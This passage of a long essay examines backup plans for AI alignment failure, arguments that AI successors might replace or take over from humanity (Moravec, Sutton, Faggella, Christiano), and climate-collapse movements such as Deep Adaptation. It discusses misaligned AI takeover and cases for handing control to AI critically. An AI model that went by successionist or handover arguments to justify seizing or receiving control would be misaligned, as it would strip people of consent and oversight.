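A partly successful backup plan could also produce a near miss, such as an AI that cares a little about humans but misunderstands what is good for us, and so keeps us alive in conditions we would hate. Finnveden's wording, that the AI should care about what humans want by their own lights, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Making an AI less spiteful looks safer than making it care about humans, because it doesn't require the AI to have a correct idea of human welfare. But an aligned AI that seems less spiteful may get worse deals from hostile AIs. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because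 rivals may not know how spiteful the AI is or may already have committed to a strategy.

A surrogate goal, such as avoiding platinum spheres, might also protect against one kind of near miss. If an error reversed an AI's goals, so that it pursued whatever it should have avoided, a strong enough aversion to the spheres would lead it to fill the universe with them rather than with suffering people. Yudkowsky considered this use of the idea.

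Some people worry that backup plans will draw effort away from prevention. Gloor also warns that safety work on a dangerous type of AI must not speed up its development. Some of the research serves both aims, since a better understanding of how training shapes character could also help with alignment. The field is still very small. CLR's 2026 summer fellowship had eight fellows, and it said "very limited capacity" was holding back its work on safe Pareto improvements.

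## Whether a successor to humanity could make the ending good

An AI without spite might still kill everyone and then do nothing worthwhile with the universe. That would be better than a vast amount of suffering, but few people would call it a good ending. For the ending to be good, something of value has to come after us. Some people expect AI to provide it. Others hope it will come from a species that might evolve on Earth long after we are gone, or from civilisations around other stars.

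Four conditions seem to matter for any such successor:

1. Experience: its life can go well or badly for it.
2. Worthwhile values: it aims at something worth valuing.
3. Continuity: it carries on something of ours, such as our knowledge, art or ways of caring for one another.
4. Consent: the people it replaces had a say.

Suppose machines inherit our music, with everyone's blessing, and fill the galaxy with concert halls, but feel nothing. Nobody would experience the concerts, and most people would think this a poor replacement for humanity. This example isolates experience better than the usual one does. *Should The Future Be Human?* describes an AI that turns the galaxy into paperclips, is not conscious, makes no art and does science only to make more paperclips. A reader who dislikes that outcome can't tell whether they object to the AI's lack of consciousness or to its values.

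To isolate the role of the AI's values, suppose it is conscious and contented but devotes the galaxy to the profits of a soft-drink company. Someone who cares only about welfare may not object, since the AI is contented. But an AI that controls a galaxy also decides which other minds exist, and if it isn't trying to create good lives, it will probably create few.

The value of continuity with humanity is harder to assess. If kind and curious beings evolved around a distant star, never having heard of us would not make their lives any worse. Their lives would count fully in an impartial total of value, even though they would not satisfy someone who wants human projects to continue. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent their extinction. But they think that if a severe threat brought humanity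 close to extinction, it might be useful to plan a successor that could preserve that value and pass it on.

Two histories with the same successors can differ in whether humans consented to being replaced. In one, the last humans freely choose to have no children and leave the world to the successors. In the other, the successors kill eight billion people. The following billion years are identical, so F, the value of failure, hardly differs, but only the second history begins with a mass murder. Someone who counts only long-run welfare can ignore both continuity and consent, but most people can't.

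### Machines as heirs

The roboticist Hans Moravec was an early enthusiast for AI successors. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his remark that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing machines that will take over. The Elon/Pew Predictions Database records a 1995 magazine headline with his forecast that robots would match human intelligence by 2040 and then displace us as the dominant form of life. According to the publisher's description of his book *Robot* (Moravec, 1999), intelligent machines will "share our goals and values", so we can think of them as the "children of our minds" and will want them to outdo us. A review of the book in The Futurist (1999) describes a long, rich retirement for humanity, though perhaps as something like pets or animals in a nature preserve.

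Moravec compares machines that surpass us to children who surpass their parents, which parents are usually glad to see. The comparison depends on the machines sharing our values, and a misaligned AI would not share them.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, argued more systematically in a September 2025 interview with Patel that succession is inevitable. His argument has four steps: humanity has no government or consensus that could decide how to run the world, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. The successors might be AIs or humans augmented by AI. Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see them as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear, and he recommends the first view.

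Patel accepted all four steps but did not share the pride. If we learned that the next generation of humans would be Nazis, he said, we would worry about handing them power, even though they were our own children. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over who holds power, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". After Patel later compared giving AIs good values to raising children, Sutton added that people should want any change to be voluntary rather than imposed. That is hard to reconcile with inevitability, because nobody can give or refuse consent to something that will happen anyway. At most, people could influence when it happens and what kind of successor they get. The first step is also weaker than it looks, because governments that agreed on very little have still signed treaties to limit nuclear weapons, and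 a treaty on AI would not need a consensus about how to run the world.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to aim for AI to succeed humanity, but only if it is a "worthy successor". By this he means an AI so capable and wise that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a symposium he held about the idea in New York in September 2025. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it, and asked whether we should let AI carry it if AI could take it much further. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, writes that Faggella also talks of "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life.

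Faggella's view gives great weight to experience and values, so a future full of paperclips would not satisfy him. But the view gives humans a reason to create good successors without giving them a reason to disappear, because the two could exist together. The galaxy has room for an enormous number of happy machines, and leaving humans the solar system would take up a negligible share of it.

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the critic Émile Torres doubts that humans and their successors could coexist for long, because we would be useless to superior beings and would use up resources they wanted. That may be right, but beings that would wipe us out for so small a gain don't seem like worthy successors. Torres also points out that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by independent AIs and hope to become posthuman themselves, for instance by uploading their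 minds to computers. If uploading works, it offers more continuity than replacement does, and the people who choose it have consented. But it does nothing for those who refuse, and a biologist at Faggella's event told Vox's reporter that only a select group would make the transition.

### Christiano's question

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If the future with an aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so the future with a good successor has to be worth more than 90.

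Christiano did not think a typical unaligned AI would meet that standard. His guess, which he held very loosely, was that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them. He thought more reflection could lower this figure to zero or raise it above 90%. The guess matters a great deal for the research group that puts survival at 5%, because if F is 25, the expected value of the future is 28.75, and 23.75 of that comes from futures in which humanity does not survive.

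Christiano also warned against sympathy without scrutiny. An AI can deserve kind treatment without deserving control, a distinction that *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* lists first among his main points. He thinks comparing AIs to our corporations is just as accurate as comparing them to our children, as optimists do. Developers may soon be able to build AIs that seem more human than humans do. If one of these had the aims of a soft-drink company, anyone who objected to giving it power might look like a monster.

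To show that at least some unaligned minds would be good successors, Christiano described a scheme that he himself called implausible and "completely insane". It goes like this:

1. Humanity simulates an Earth and lets evolution run until a civilisation appears that is slightly less mature than ours.
2. Before trusting the simulated people, we test whether they would hand over their own world to a suitable simulated civilisation rather than run a 10% risk of extinction. A suitable civilisation is one that would apply the same test.
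3. If they pass, we show them the real world and give them control of it.
4. If every cooperative civilisation does this, each gives up its own world and receives another, and all of them avoid the 10% risk. Uncooperative civilisations take their chances at home and receive nothing.
5. We can't be sure that we are not being tested in the same way. If we are, willingness to hand over control is what gets us out.

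Forethought separates two arguments. The moral one is the Golden Rule. The simulated people are in our position, so we should treat them as we would want their counterparts to treat us. The pragmatic one relies on the fifth step, and an example shows how much. Suppose the original gamble is worth 90, the simulated successors are worth only 50 to us, escape from a simulation is worth 100 and failing the test is worth 0. If q is the chance that we are inside a test, cooperating is worth 50(1 − q) + 100q and refusing is worth 90(1 − q), so cooperating is better only if q is above about 29%.

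Readers objected that a simulated civilisation has less computing power than the one simulating it and must in turn simulate others. Control could therefore pass only to ever smaller civilisations, unless the testers predicted how their subjects would behave without running the whole test. Predicting aliens' behaviour might be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution could study the aliens under many conditions. But that creates a moral problem, since a civilisation that fails the test may consist of conscious people, and if one in ten passes, nine fail for every successor.

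The argument also works best for minds with an origin like ours. Companies train today's AIs on text and rewards, so the symmetry that makes the Golden Rule attractive is much weaker for these AIs. Christiano still wanted people to build aligned AI if they could, because it would let humanity keep thinking before making an irreversible choice. He regarded a good successor as a plausible plan B, which is more ambitious than shaping a misaligned AI to do less harm.

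### Loyalty, consciousness and motive

Would we have to make way for an AI that was better than us in every respect? In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for taking the human side. The Vox article replies that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. As a theory of value, this doesn't justify favoring humans, because a conscious AI would also be valuable to itself. It is more convincing as a statement of loyalty, since a mother can rescue her own child first without believing that other children are worth less.

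Loyalty to existing people is a good reason not to kill or abandon them for the sake of better beings, but it doesn't justify preferring an empty universe to a happy one after those people have died. So someone can try as hard as they can to prevent humanity from being replaced and still hope for a good successor if they fail.

Another doubt is whether the machines would feel anything. The astronomer Martin Rees makes his answer depend on this in an interview with Faggella titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Nobody can currently check whether a machine is conscious, because there is no agreed test, and a system trained on what people write about their feelings can describe feelings whether or not it has any. If a successor's future would be worth 60 with consciousness and nothing without it, a 30% chance of consciousness reduces its expected value to 18.

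Unaligned AIs might be more valuable successors than people assume. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people dismiss them because they picture a paperclip maximiser with alien or random preferences, which may be a stereotype. AIs might also have richer experiences than ours. But replacing humanity too early is harder to correct than waiting too long. If humanity waits, it can still create conscious machines later, but once extinct it can't discover that its successors aren't conscious and try again.

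Talk of succession may also make it easier to take the risk. Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that AI progress and its dangers are painful to think about, and that this discomfort favours ideologies in which replacing humanity is not a catastrophe. Kulveit adds that less extreme beliefs can also relieve the discomfort, such as that it's better if the good guys build the technology, or that the risk is not that high.

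This may explain why the view spreads, but it can't show that the view is false. Moravec held it long before anyone was racing to build such systems. The suspicion does matter when the person who says extinction would be acceptable also decides how much risk to take, because that belief removes much of the reason for caution. Christiano had a similar worry, that the subject gave people an excuse to hope for the best without real justification when they would get only one attempt.

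### The dispute in 2026

Nobody seems to know how many people want AI to replace us. In May, Vox said the view was not fringe and reported that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had attended Faggella's symposium. In November, the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who had just moved to San Francisco, thought the view did not seem popular or common. But in *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo reports having overheard people say that humans could all disappear if something better replaced them. Symposium attendance and overheard remarks are thin evidence either way.

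Some of the reasoning is also thin. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that he didn't mind if humans died out, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would therefore live on. But a text can survive without anyone caring about what its author cared about. For example, a system could learn every love letter ever written and use them only to write better advertisements.

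In October Musk, once Page's opponent, wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) collects reactions from people who took him to mean that machines should replace us. Musk didn't quite say that, since humanity could succeed in this way and still survive. Torres also asserts, without citing a survey, that practically none of the 8.3 billion people alive want digital beings to take over.

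Teslo is more troubled by "handoverism", the hope that humanity will survive but let a benevolent AI direct its future. One of her examples is Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. She asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in. Marshall (2026) warns in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. People who survived a handover could still object to it, but they might be unable to reverse it.

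Most of the public argument about AI risk does not address whether a successor could make humanity's ending good. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated human extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about matters such as how fast AI would advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

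If the successionists did seek consent, they would struggle to get it. A majority vote can't authorise the killing of those who voted no. People would have to be free to decline and go on living, and to have children who could decline in turn. As long as anyone declined, humanity would survive alongside its successors. Requiring consent therefore rules out replacement by AI unless the last humans all choose it for themselves.

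### Another intelligent species on Earth

If a pandemic killed every human but left other animals alive, a new intelligent, technological species might evolve, without anyone building it or being displaced by it. A species descended from mammals or birds would very probably have experiences. Its values are harder to guess, but it might well have evolved to live in groups and care for its young, as we did.

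Extinction would then be a smaller loss than it seems. Let r be the chance that such a species appears, and suppose its future would be worth 80 on the scale where human survival is worth 100, after allowing for the chance that it destroys itself too. Then F is 80r. If r is 10%, F is 8 and the loss from extinction is 92. If r is 90%, F is 72 and the loss is 28. Delay would reduce the value somewhat. If the good future would otherwise last a billion years and its end date is fixed, a delay of 100 million years would lose a tenth of it.

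Another civilisation could evolve after humanity only if the disaster left the Earth and its surroundings free for it. A misaligned AI that spread through the solar system could stop that from happening. Someone who expects intelligence to evolve again should therefore think an AI takeover much worse than a pandemic that kills as many people.

There seems to be enough time for a successor to humanity to evolve. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and it took only 66 million years for the small mammals that outlived the dinosaurs to evolve into us. Crows, octopuses and apes all solve difficult problems, and their last common ancestor was probably a simple worm-like animal, so a fair degree of intelligence has evolved more than once. But as far as anyone knows, cumulative technology has appeared in only one lineage in more than 500 million years of complex animal life. Australia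 and Madagascar were isolated for tens of millions of years, and neither produced a technological species of its own.

Our own existence tells us little about the odds. However rare intelligence is, only intelligent beings can wonder about it, so they will always find that it evolved at least once on their planet. The timing may tell us more. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter considered what happens if intelligence requires several steps, each so improbable that it would usually take much longer than a planet's habitable lifetime. On the rare planets where all n steps happen within a lifetime T, the average time left after the last one is

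T/(n + 1).

If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and we appeared with a billion years left, our timing fits four or five hard steps. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie et al., 2021) uses a related argument to conclude that the expected time for the transitions probably exceeds the Earth's lifetime. *A Reassessment of the "Hard-Steps" Model for the Evolution of Intelligent Life* (Mills et al., 2025) suggests instead that some steps may have had to wait for conditions such as enough oxygen, and then happened fairly readily.

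The chance that a technological species evolves again depends on which steps were hard. Surviving animals would not have to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells. If the last hard step was one of those, a successor could be almost certain. For example, if the remaining steps take 200 million years on average, the chance that they happen within a billion years is 1 − e⁻⁵, or about 99%. If the step from clever animals to technology is itself hard and takes 10 billion years on average, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.1), or just under 10%. The isolated continents are some evidence for the lower figure, but present evidence can't exclude either, so it would be unwise to treat extinction as a minor loss because some animals, such as crows, are clever.

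### Civilisations elsewhere

Aliens might also replace us, but only if they could reach the places we would have settled. A happy civilisation too far away to do so would be just as happy if we survived, so its existence doesn't reduce the loss from our extinction. Suppose that after our extinction other civilisations would eventually settle 30% of what we would have settled, and use it 80% as well. F would then be 24, and the loss from extinction would be 76. As on Earth, an expanding misaligned AI could prevent this replacement by reaching those places first.

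*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the absence of any sign of aliens should surprise us less than it usually does. People estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the number of suitable planets and the chance that life begins on one. Some of these factors are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so a single best guess for each can give a galaxy full of aliens even though the full range of uncertainty leaves a large chance of none. Given that we have seen no sign of aliens, the paper puts the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%.

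These figures depend heavily on how the researchers modelled the origin of life, but they leave a substantial chance that no aliens will reach our part of the universe. Even if some do, we know nothing about what they value. An alien machine that had wiped out its makers could settle the region without bringing anything of value to it.

### A record for whoever comes next

A species that evolves here in 100 million years, or a visitor from elsewhere, would have more continuity with us if it could learn about us. *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon* (2018), by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, proposes making this possible by burying information about humanity and samples of human DNA beneath the lunar surface. The Moon has no weather, flowing water or drifting continents to destroy an archive. Small craters or trenches in an obviously artificial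 pattern would mark the spot. Spacecraft already bound for the Moon could carry the material as extra cargo to keep the cost down.

Turchin and Denkenberger hope the finders would use the archive to reconstruct *Homo sapiens* and human culture. They also want it to explain how humanity died, perhaps through a recording that continues until the end, so the finders could avoid the same fate. To estimate the value of this warning, suppose there is a 10% chance that finders will exist, a 20% chance that they will locate and understand the archive, and a future worth 80 if they survive. If the warning raises their chance of survival by 5 percentage points, the archive adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 80, or 0.08, to F. For the group at 5% survival, this small gain is worth almost as much as adding 0.08 percentage points to humanity's own chance of survival, and the archive would cost little.

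The archive could also do harm. An account of how an engineered virus killed everyone might help someone make another, so a sensible archive would describe dangers without giving instructions for producing them. The finders would also have no obligation to be kind to any humans they revived, who would begin life as the only members of their species and dependent on strangers. For that reason, the archive's creators might reasonably leave out the DNA.

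If humanity leaves an archive behind, most likely nobody will ever read it. If only experiences matter, an unread archive is worth nothing, even if it describes the experiences people once had. One reader of Christiano's essay, however, took comfort in the thought that humanity, even if extinct, would have left a permanent mark on the universe. Another was baffled that anyone could care about a mark that no one would see.

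The philosopher G. E. Moore posed a similar question in 1903. He imagined two worlds that nobody could ever see, one beautiful and one a heap of filth, and judged it better that the beautiful one exist. Someone who agrees may think the same of a buried library. But even on Moore's view, it would be odd to give the library much weight compared with a single inhabited town, and an archive is a poor substitute for a successor. It would most surely benefit people alive now, who may want to decide together what they would like others to know about them.

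## Preparing for collapse in the sustainability movement

Leaving a record on the Moon is one way to prepare for failure. Some environmentalists are preparing for a nearer failure, the breakdown of their own societies, by asking how people could get through it decently. The sustainability movement has long promised that governments and companies could reform in time to keep modern life going. A minority within the movement think that promise was false, and want the movement to stop making it and help people adapt, grieve and look after one another.

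People who hold this view predict that societies will break down whatever anyone does, and they advise preparing for that openly. The advice can be good even if the prediction is wrong, since a town that has practised living without electricity for a month will also cope better with a bad storm. But how much people should give up to prepare depends on the prediction.

### Deep Adaptation

Jem Bendell, a British professor of sustainability leadership, spent two decades arguing that business could help solve environmental problems. In 2017 he took leave to read the latest climate research. In *Deep Adaptation* (Bendell, 2018), he told others in his field that he expected "an inevitable near-term societal collapse due to climate change". An academic journal had asked for major changes, so he released the paper through his university. He told the environmental news site Grist that people downloaded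 it more than a million times over the next year and a half.

He defines collapse as the uneven ending of the normal ways people get food, shelter, security, pleasure, identity and meaning. His argument begins with the climate. Warming, melting and sea-level rise were already near the high end of earlier predictions. Much of the change was also non-linear, meaning out of proportion to its cause, and he thought feedbacks would probably make it unstoppable. For example, melting ice exposes dark water, which absorbs more heat and melts more ice. Harvests would then fail, and hunger, disease, migration and war would follow, in rich countries too.

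Bendell says little in the paper about how a damaged climate would bring down a society. In the 2020 revision, he says he has not proved that collapse is inevitable. His belief that it is inevitable is a personal conclusion, based on an overview of social, economic and political factors that he had not yet published. Some of his figures describe slower damage, such as projections that China's rice and maize yields will fall by 36% and 45% by the end of this century. Losses that large would be very serious, but they would leave decades to respond.

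In place of a plan, Bendell offers questions for communities to discuss:

1. Resilience: what do we most want to keep, and how? The answer may be a way of treating one another as well as a sea wall.
2. Relinquishment: what should we give up because keeping it would do more harm? His examples include retreating from coastlines, closing vulnerable industrial sites and expecting to consume less.
3. Restoration: what can we bring back to help us? People might rewild land, eat with the seasons or revive forms of play that need no electricity.
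4. Reconciliation: with what and whom can we make peace as we face our mortality? Bendell added this question later, because he thinks people who act from suppressed panic will do more harm.

He also wants work on local currencies, small-scale production of drugs such as aspirin, support for refugees, and ways to secure nuclear sites if a society fails. Alongside these preparations, he still wants deep cuts in carbon emissions to limit collapse.

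### Collapse and extinction

Bendell summed up his position as "inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction". These are different events. By Toby Ord's definition, even a worldwide collapse is not an existential catastrophe if people eventually recover. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, points out in Grist that people around the Mediterranean grew taller and healthier after the Roman empire fell. He doesn't expect a modern collapse to go as well, partly because the world now has about 10,000 stockpiled nuclear warheads.

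Loose language makes the two easy to confuse. Roy Scranton, another writer who expects collapse, asks how to live as the "world" breaks apart. In *Impasse*, a review of Scranton's book of the same name, Cummins recalls that his wife used to say the world wasn't going to survive, and he would answer that the planet and the cockroaches would still be here. Most of what Scranton and Bendell describe lies between these two, with many people still alive but living very differently.

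Bendell's paper mentions one route to extinction, in which societies collapse, nuclear power stations melt down and radiation kills everyone. He took the scenario from Guy McPherson, a retired ecologist, and said he could find no evidence for or against it. *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* (Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt, 2020) replied with a rough calculation that if all 450 reactors each released as much radiation as Chernobyl, the average dose per square mile worldwide would be lower than Ukraine's in 1986. This comparison is too optimistic because most of Chernobyl's fallout landed outside Ukraine, but even several times Ukraine's dose would be far too low to kill everyone.

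In *'What do we value most?'* (2026), Bendell defines collapse as a decline, however slow, from which a society cannot return to its earlier state. Nick Bostrom would call it an existential catastrophe if humanity could never regain advanced technology. Bendell is less attached to what would be lost. In notes on his critics' essay, he wrote that the end of industrial consumer societies would not mean "doom" for the hundreds of millions who suffer under the present system. This claim is doubtful, since many of the poorest people depend on industrial fertiliser, vaccines and imported grain.

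### The dispute over the science

Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt were climate activists themselves. They agreed with Bendell that there was an emergency, that governments were failing to respond and that some form of collapse was plausible. But they denied that collapse was inevitable, and accused him of relying on scientists with outlying views and on unreliable websites.

One dispute concerned Arctic ice. Bendell had reported a prediction by the oceanographer Peter Wadhams that an ice-free summer would come within a few years and add 50% to the warming that human carbon dioxide had caused. Nicholas and colleagues answered that adding this much, about 0.4°C, would require the Arctic to be ice-free all year, and that ice-free summers would add only about 0.15°C. Bendell accepted the correction but replied that one ice-free summer makes others more likely, until the ice is gone all year. He also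 protested that he had never given a date, which is a weak defence because he had repeated Wadhams's forecast and introduced him as one of the world's most eminent climate scientists.

Later assessments help settle these disputes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, published its most recent full assessment between 2021 and 2023.

| Claim | Bendell | Nicholas and colleagues | Later assessments |
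|---|---|---|---|
| Ice-free Arctic summer | Cites a forecast of "the next few years" | Before 2050 | IPCC: likely at least once before 2050. About 4.6 million square kilometres of ice remained in September 2025 |
| Sudden release of methane from the seabed | Scientists cannot rule it out in the near term | Unlikely this century | IPCC: very unlikely to alter the course of warming noticeably this century |
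| Runaway warming | May already have begun | Human emissions still dominate | IPCC: warming remains almost proportional to total carbon dioxide emissions, and would roughly stop if net emissions reached zero |
| Warming by 2100 | Over 6°C on current emissions pathways | No figure | UN Environment Programme (2025): about 2.8°C under current policies |

The critics were mostly right about the physical claims. But Bendell's warning that the world might pass 1.5°C of warming by about 2030 has held up well, since 2024 was the first calendar year above that level. The critics were also too reassuring about tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a change sustains itself. They noted that a much-discussed "cascade" of tipping points would begin at 2°C at the earliest. But a 2022 review by David Armstrong McKay, the scientist they had relied on for Arctic ice, and his colleagues found that several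 tipping points become likely between 1.5 and 2°C. One of these is the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, though the ice would take centuries or longer to melt.

None of these assessments gives a probability that societies will collapse, but governments do take severe disruption seriously. Grist reports that a British security assessment, which the government first suppressed, found a "realistic possibility" of global competition for food from the early 2030s. That finding supports preparing for severe disruption, but it falls far short of showing that collapse is inevitable.

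Bendell says that his critics misrepresented him 26 times, and that nobody has to believe in inevitable collapse to take part in Deep Adaptation. The critics had read him correctly on the second point, because the original abstract of *Deep adaptation* (2018) describes the agenda as "premised on the view that social collapse is now inevitable". He changed this to "likely, inevitable or already unfolding" in the 2020 abstract.

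Some of the disagreement is about what Deep Adaptation is for. In *A life changed by collapse (mine)* (2024), Bendell reports that the climate scientist Will Steffen called the framework a helpful way to seek transformation, while another climate scientist, Michael Mann, called Bendell's conclusions wrong on the science. In *deep adaptation its critics* (2020), Adrian Ivakhiv, who has studied religion, describes Deep Adaptation as a spiritual movement and says that people arguing about evidence can miss its purpose. Steffen and Mann could both be right, because a group can comfort its members whether or not its founder's forecast is true. But people also left jobs and moved house after reading the Deep Adaptation paper, so it mattered to them whether the forecast was right.

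### Whether expecting collapse makes people give up

Nicholas and colleagues thought that Deep Adaptation would also weaken the climate movement. If governments are about to fall, protesters have little reason to demand new laws from them. The critics cited a survey of 50,000 people in which those who thought climate change unstoppable were less likely to act or to support climate policies. That is a correlation, and people who dislike climate policies may find it convenient to think them useless. (Experiments on bleak messages are a better test.)

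Bendell was surprised that some of his readers, rather than giving up, left their jobs to join Extinction Rebellion, a protest group that blocked roads to demand faster action. A defence in The Ecologist, *Is Deep Adaptation good science?*, says that expecting collapse has led activists to do things they might not have done otherwise. The critics accepted that the message affects some people this way, but their more basic objection still stands. Collapse comes in degrees, so there is nearly always further damage to prevent, and a person who treats collapse as a single settled event may stop looking for ways to prevent that damage.

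Critics also objected that the paper was unfair to poor countries. Its 13,181 words did not include "justice", "equality", "racial" or "colonial", though the people who did least to cause climate change will suffer most from it. Rich communities that spend their effort on their own resilience are in effect saving themselves and leaving others behind. In *To criticise Deep Adaptation, start here*, published by openDemocracy in August 2020, Bendell accepted part of this criticism, writing that participants tended to be middle-class people in consumer societies and that their emphasis on grief and love could seem self-soothing.

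The groups have done some practical good. When lockdowns stranded migrant construction workers near Auroville in India, the local Deep Adaptation group quickly organised help. The Hungarian branch has more than 25,000 members on Facebook and has taught self-defence and permaculture, a way of growing food that imitates natural ecosystems. But Maya Frost, who counsels people distressed about collapse, told Grist that weekly conversations about it can be "like ripping off the scab every week". Bendell started an organic farm in Bali and offered free courses to local farmers, but they showed less interest than he had hoped.

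He has since changed his forecast in *I was wrong to conclude collapse is inevitable…* (2023), saying that collapse had already begun when he called it inevitable. His book *Breaking Together* (2023) dates the start to before 2016, when he says measures of the quality of life began to level off or fall. Worldwide figures don't fit this well. The UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, rose until 2019, fell for two years during the pandemic and then recovered to a record high.

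The new claim is also harder to test. In 2018 Bendell predicted disruptions to the basic functioning of societies within ten years, which people can check in 2028. If collapse is instead a slow, irreversible decline, a good year wouldn't disprove it, because that year may be only a pause. The environmental historian Dagomar Degroot sees no sign of an imminent collapse in the usual sense of a massive, abrupt fall in population. He expects many people to leave the coasts of the United States over the next century or two, and asks when that would count as a collapse and when as successful adaptation. Bendell now regrets predicting in the book that consumer lifestyles would probably disappear from most countries by 2030. He has added two more questions to his framework, about what people can take back from dominant systems and what they can nurture.

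### Hospice care for institutions

Vanessa Machado de Oliveira, who also publishes as Vanessa Andreotti, wrote *Hospicing Modernity* (2021). She thinks the modern way of life is dying and that people should accompany it as a hospice nurse accompanies a patient, without trying to rescue it. In a conversation with Habiba Nabatu in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, she compares an outdated institution to the Leaning Tower of Pisa. If it crashes, it wastes resources and hurts people, but if it "falls softly", it can be like a rotting tree trunk that feeds new plants.

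Nabatu's organisation is trying this and plans to close within five years. The recommendations accompanying the conversation mostly concern how people should behave during an ending. They should learn to stay with painful feelings without expecting rescue, distrust descriptions that claim to fit everyone, put inquiry before consensus, and continue the work with compassion and accountability. Machado de Oliveira told Grist that people who have never dealt with their feelings about loss will be too stunned to coordinate when it comes. She has seen people respond to the idea of collapse by avoiding it, arming themselves, partying, wanting to die or deciding that humans are the problem.

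This is sensible advice for an organisation that has decided to close, but it gives little help with deciding which institutions are dying. A charitable foundation can give away its money and close, but a city that let its water company collapse would risk cholera. Somebody has to judge whether an institution is beyond repair, and its enemies will often be the first to say that it is. Some failing institutions may also be worth keeping. *Ross Mittiga, Climate Change as Political Catastrophe* (Brinkmann, 2025) summarises Mittiga's argument that anyone who cares about justice, legitimacy or the rule of law should try to avoid a political catastrophe. Courts and elections may work badly now, but people would need them even more during a collapse.

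### Scranton's pessimism

In *Impasse* (2025), Roy Scranton, who teaches English at the University of Notre Dame, argues at length against the belief in progress. According to Frank Kaminski's review, *Impasse by Roy Scranton* (2025), the book draws on the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who thought that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, which takes more and more energy, until the added complexity is no longer worth the energy it takes. Scranton thinks every proposed remedy for climate change, from carbon taxes to geoengineering, adds complexity and so may hasten collapse.

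Roy Scranton recommends "ethical pessimism", which he distinguishes from despair. In *Optimism Won't Cool the Planet*, he explains that this means accepting limits, expecting suffering, treating other people as vulnerable and fallible like ourselves, and making whatever repairs we can. In the University of Notre Dame's *In new research, Roy Scranton explores climate change*, he describes it as "doing what you can now, not in some utopian future". Mann has nevertheless called him "the ultimate doomist", according to Literary Hub's *Lessons in Living in the Anthropocene*.

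Scranton's ethics are more convincing than his forecast. He writes that we almost certainly can't fix climate change and probably can't stop it. But 2°C of warming would do much less harm than 3°C, and a world that cannot avoid the first may still avoid the second. Not every remedy adds complexity, either, since a solar panel runs without fuel and so needs no mine, railway or boiler to operate. He also cites research on "depressive realism", the finding that mildly depressed people judge reality more accurately, but Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues failed to replicate the classic experiment in 2022. Still, people can accept Scranton's advice about compassion and repair without sharing his forecast, and following it seems unlikely to leave anyone worse off.

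### The patient and the civilisation

The hospice comparison understates how uncertain collapse is, though it is attractive because most people know of a death that good care made easier. A doctor who tells a patient that a cancer is incurable has records of thousands of similar patients. No global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed, so forecasters have to extrapolate from Rome or from models. Unlike a tumour's growth, a civilisation's prognosis also depends on what its members believe, because warming will be worse if enough voters decide that cutting emissions is pointless.

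Consent is a further difficulty. A competent adult may refuse even treatment that would work, but a civilisation has no single will, and many of the people with most at stake are children or not yet born. The closer comparison is with a child too young to decide. Parents and doctors must act in the child's interests, and they need very strong evidence before stopping treatment that might save the child's life. By that standard, a contested forecast of collapse can't justify giving up on prevention.

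Preparing people for the worst may still be justified, because it need not mean giving up on prevention. Medicine makes a similar distinction between hospice and palliative care. To enter hospice under Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, a patient must usually have a prognosis of six months or less and give up treatment meant to cure the illness. Palliative care treats pain, distress and practical problems, and a patient can have it alongside any other treatment. Bendell's proposal is closer to palliative care because he wants both adaptation and carbon cuts, while Machado de Oliveira's advice about institutions is closer to hospice.

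Doctors used to worry that palliative care would make patients give up. In 2010 the oncologist Jennifer Temel and colleagues published a trial of 151 patients newly diagnosed with advanced lung cancer. All received standard cancer treatment, and half, chosen at random, also met palliative care specialists from the start.

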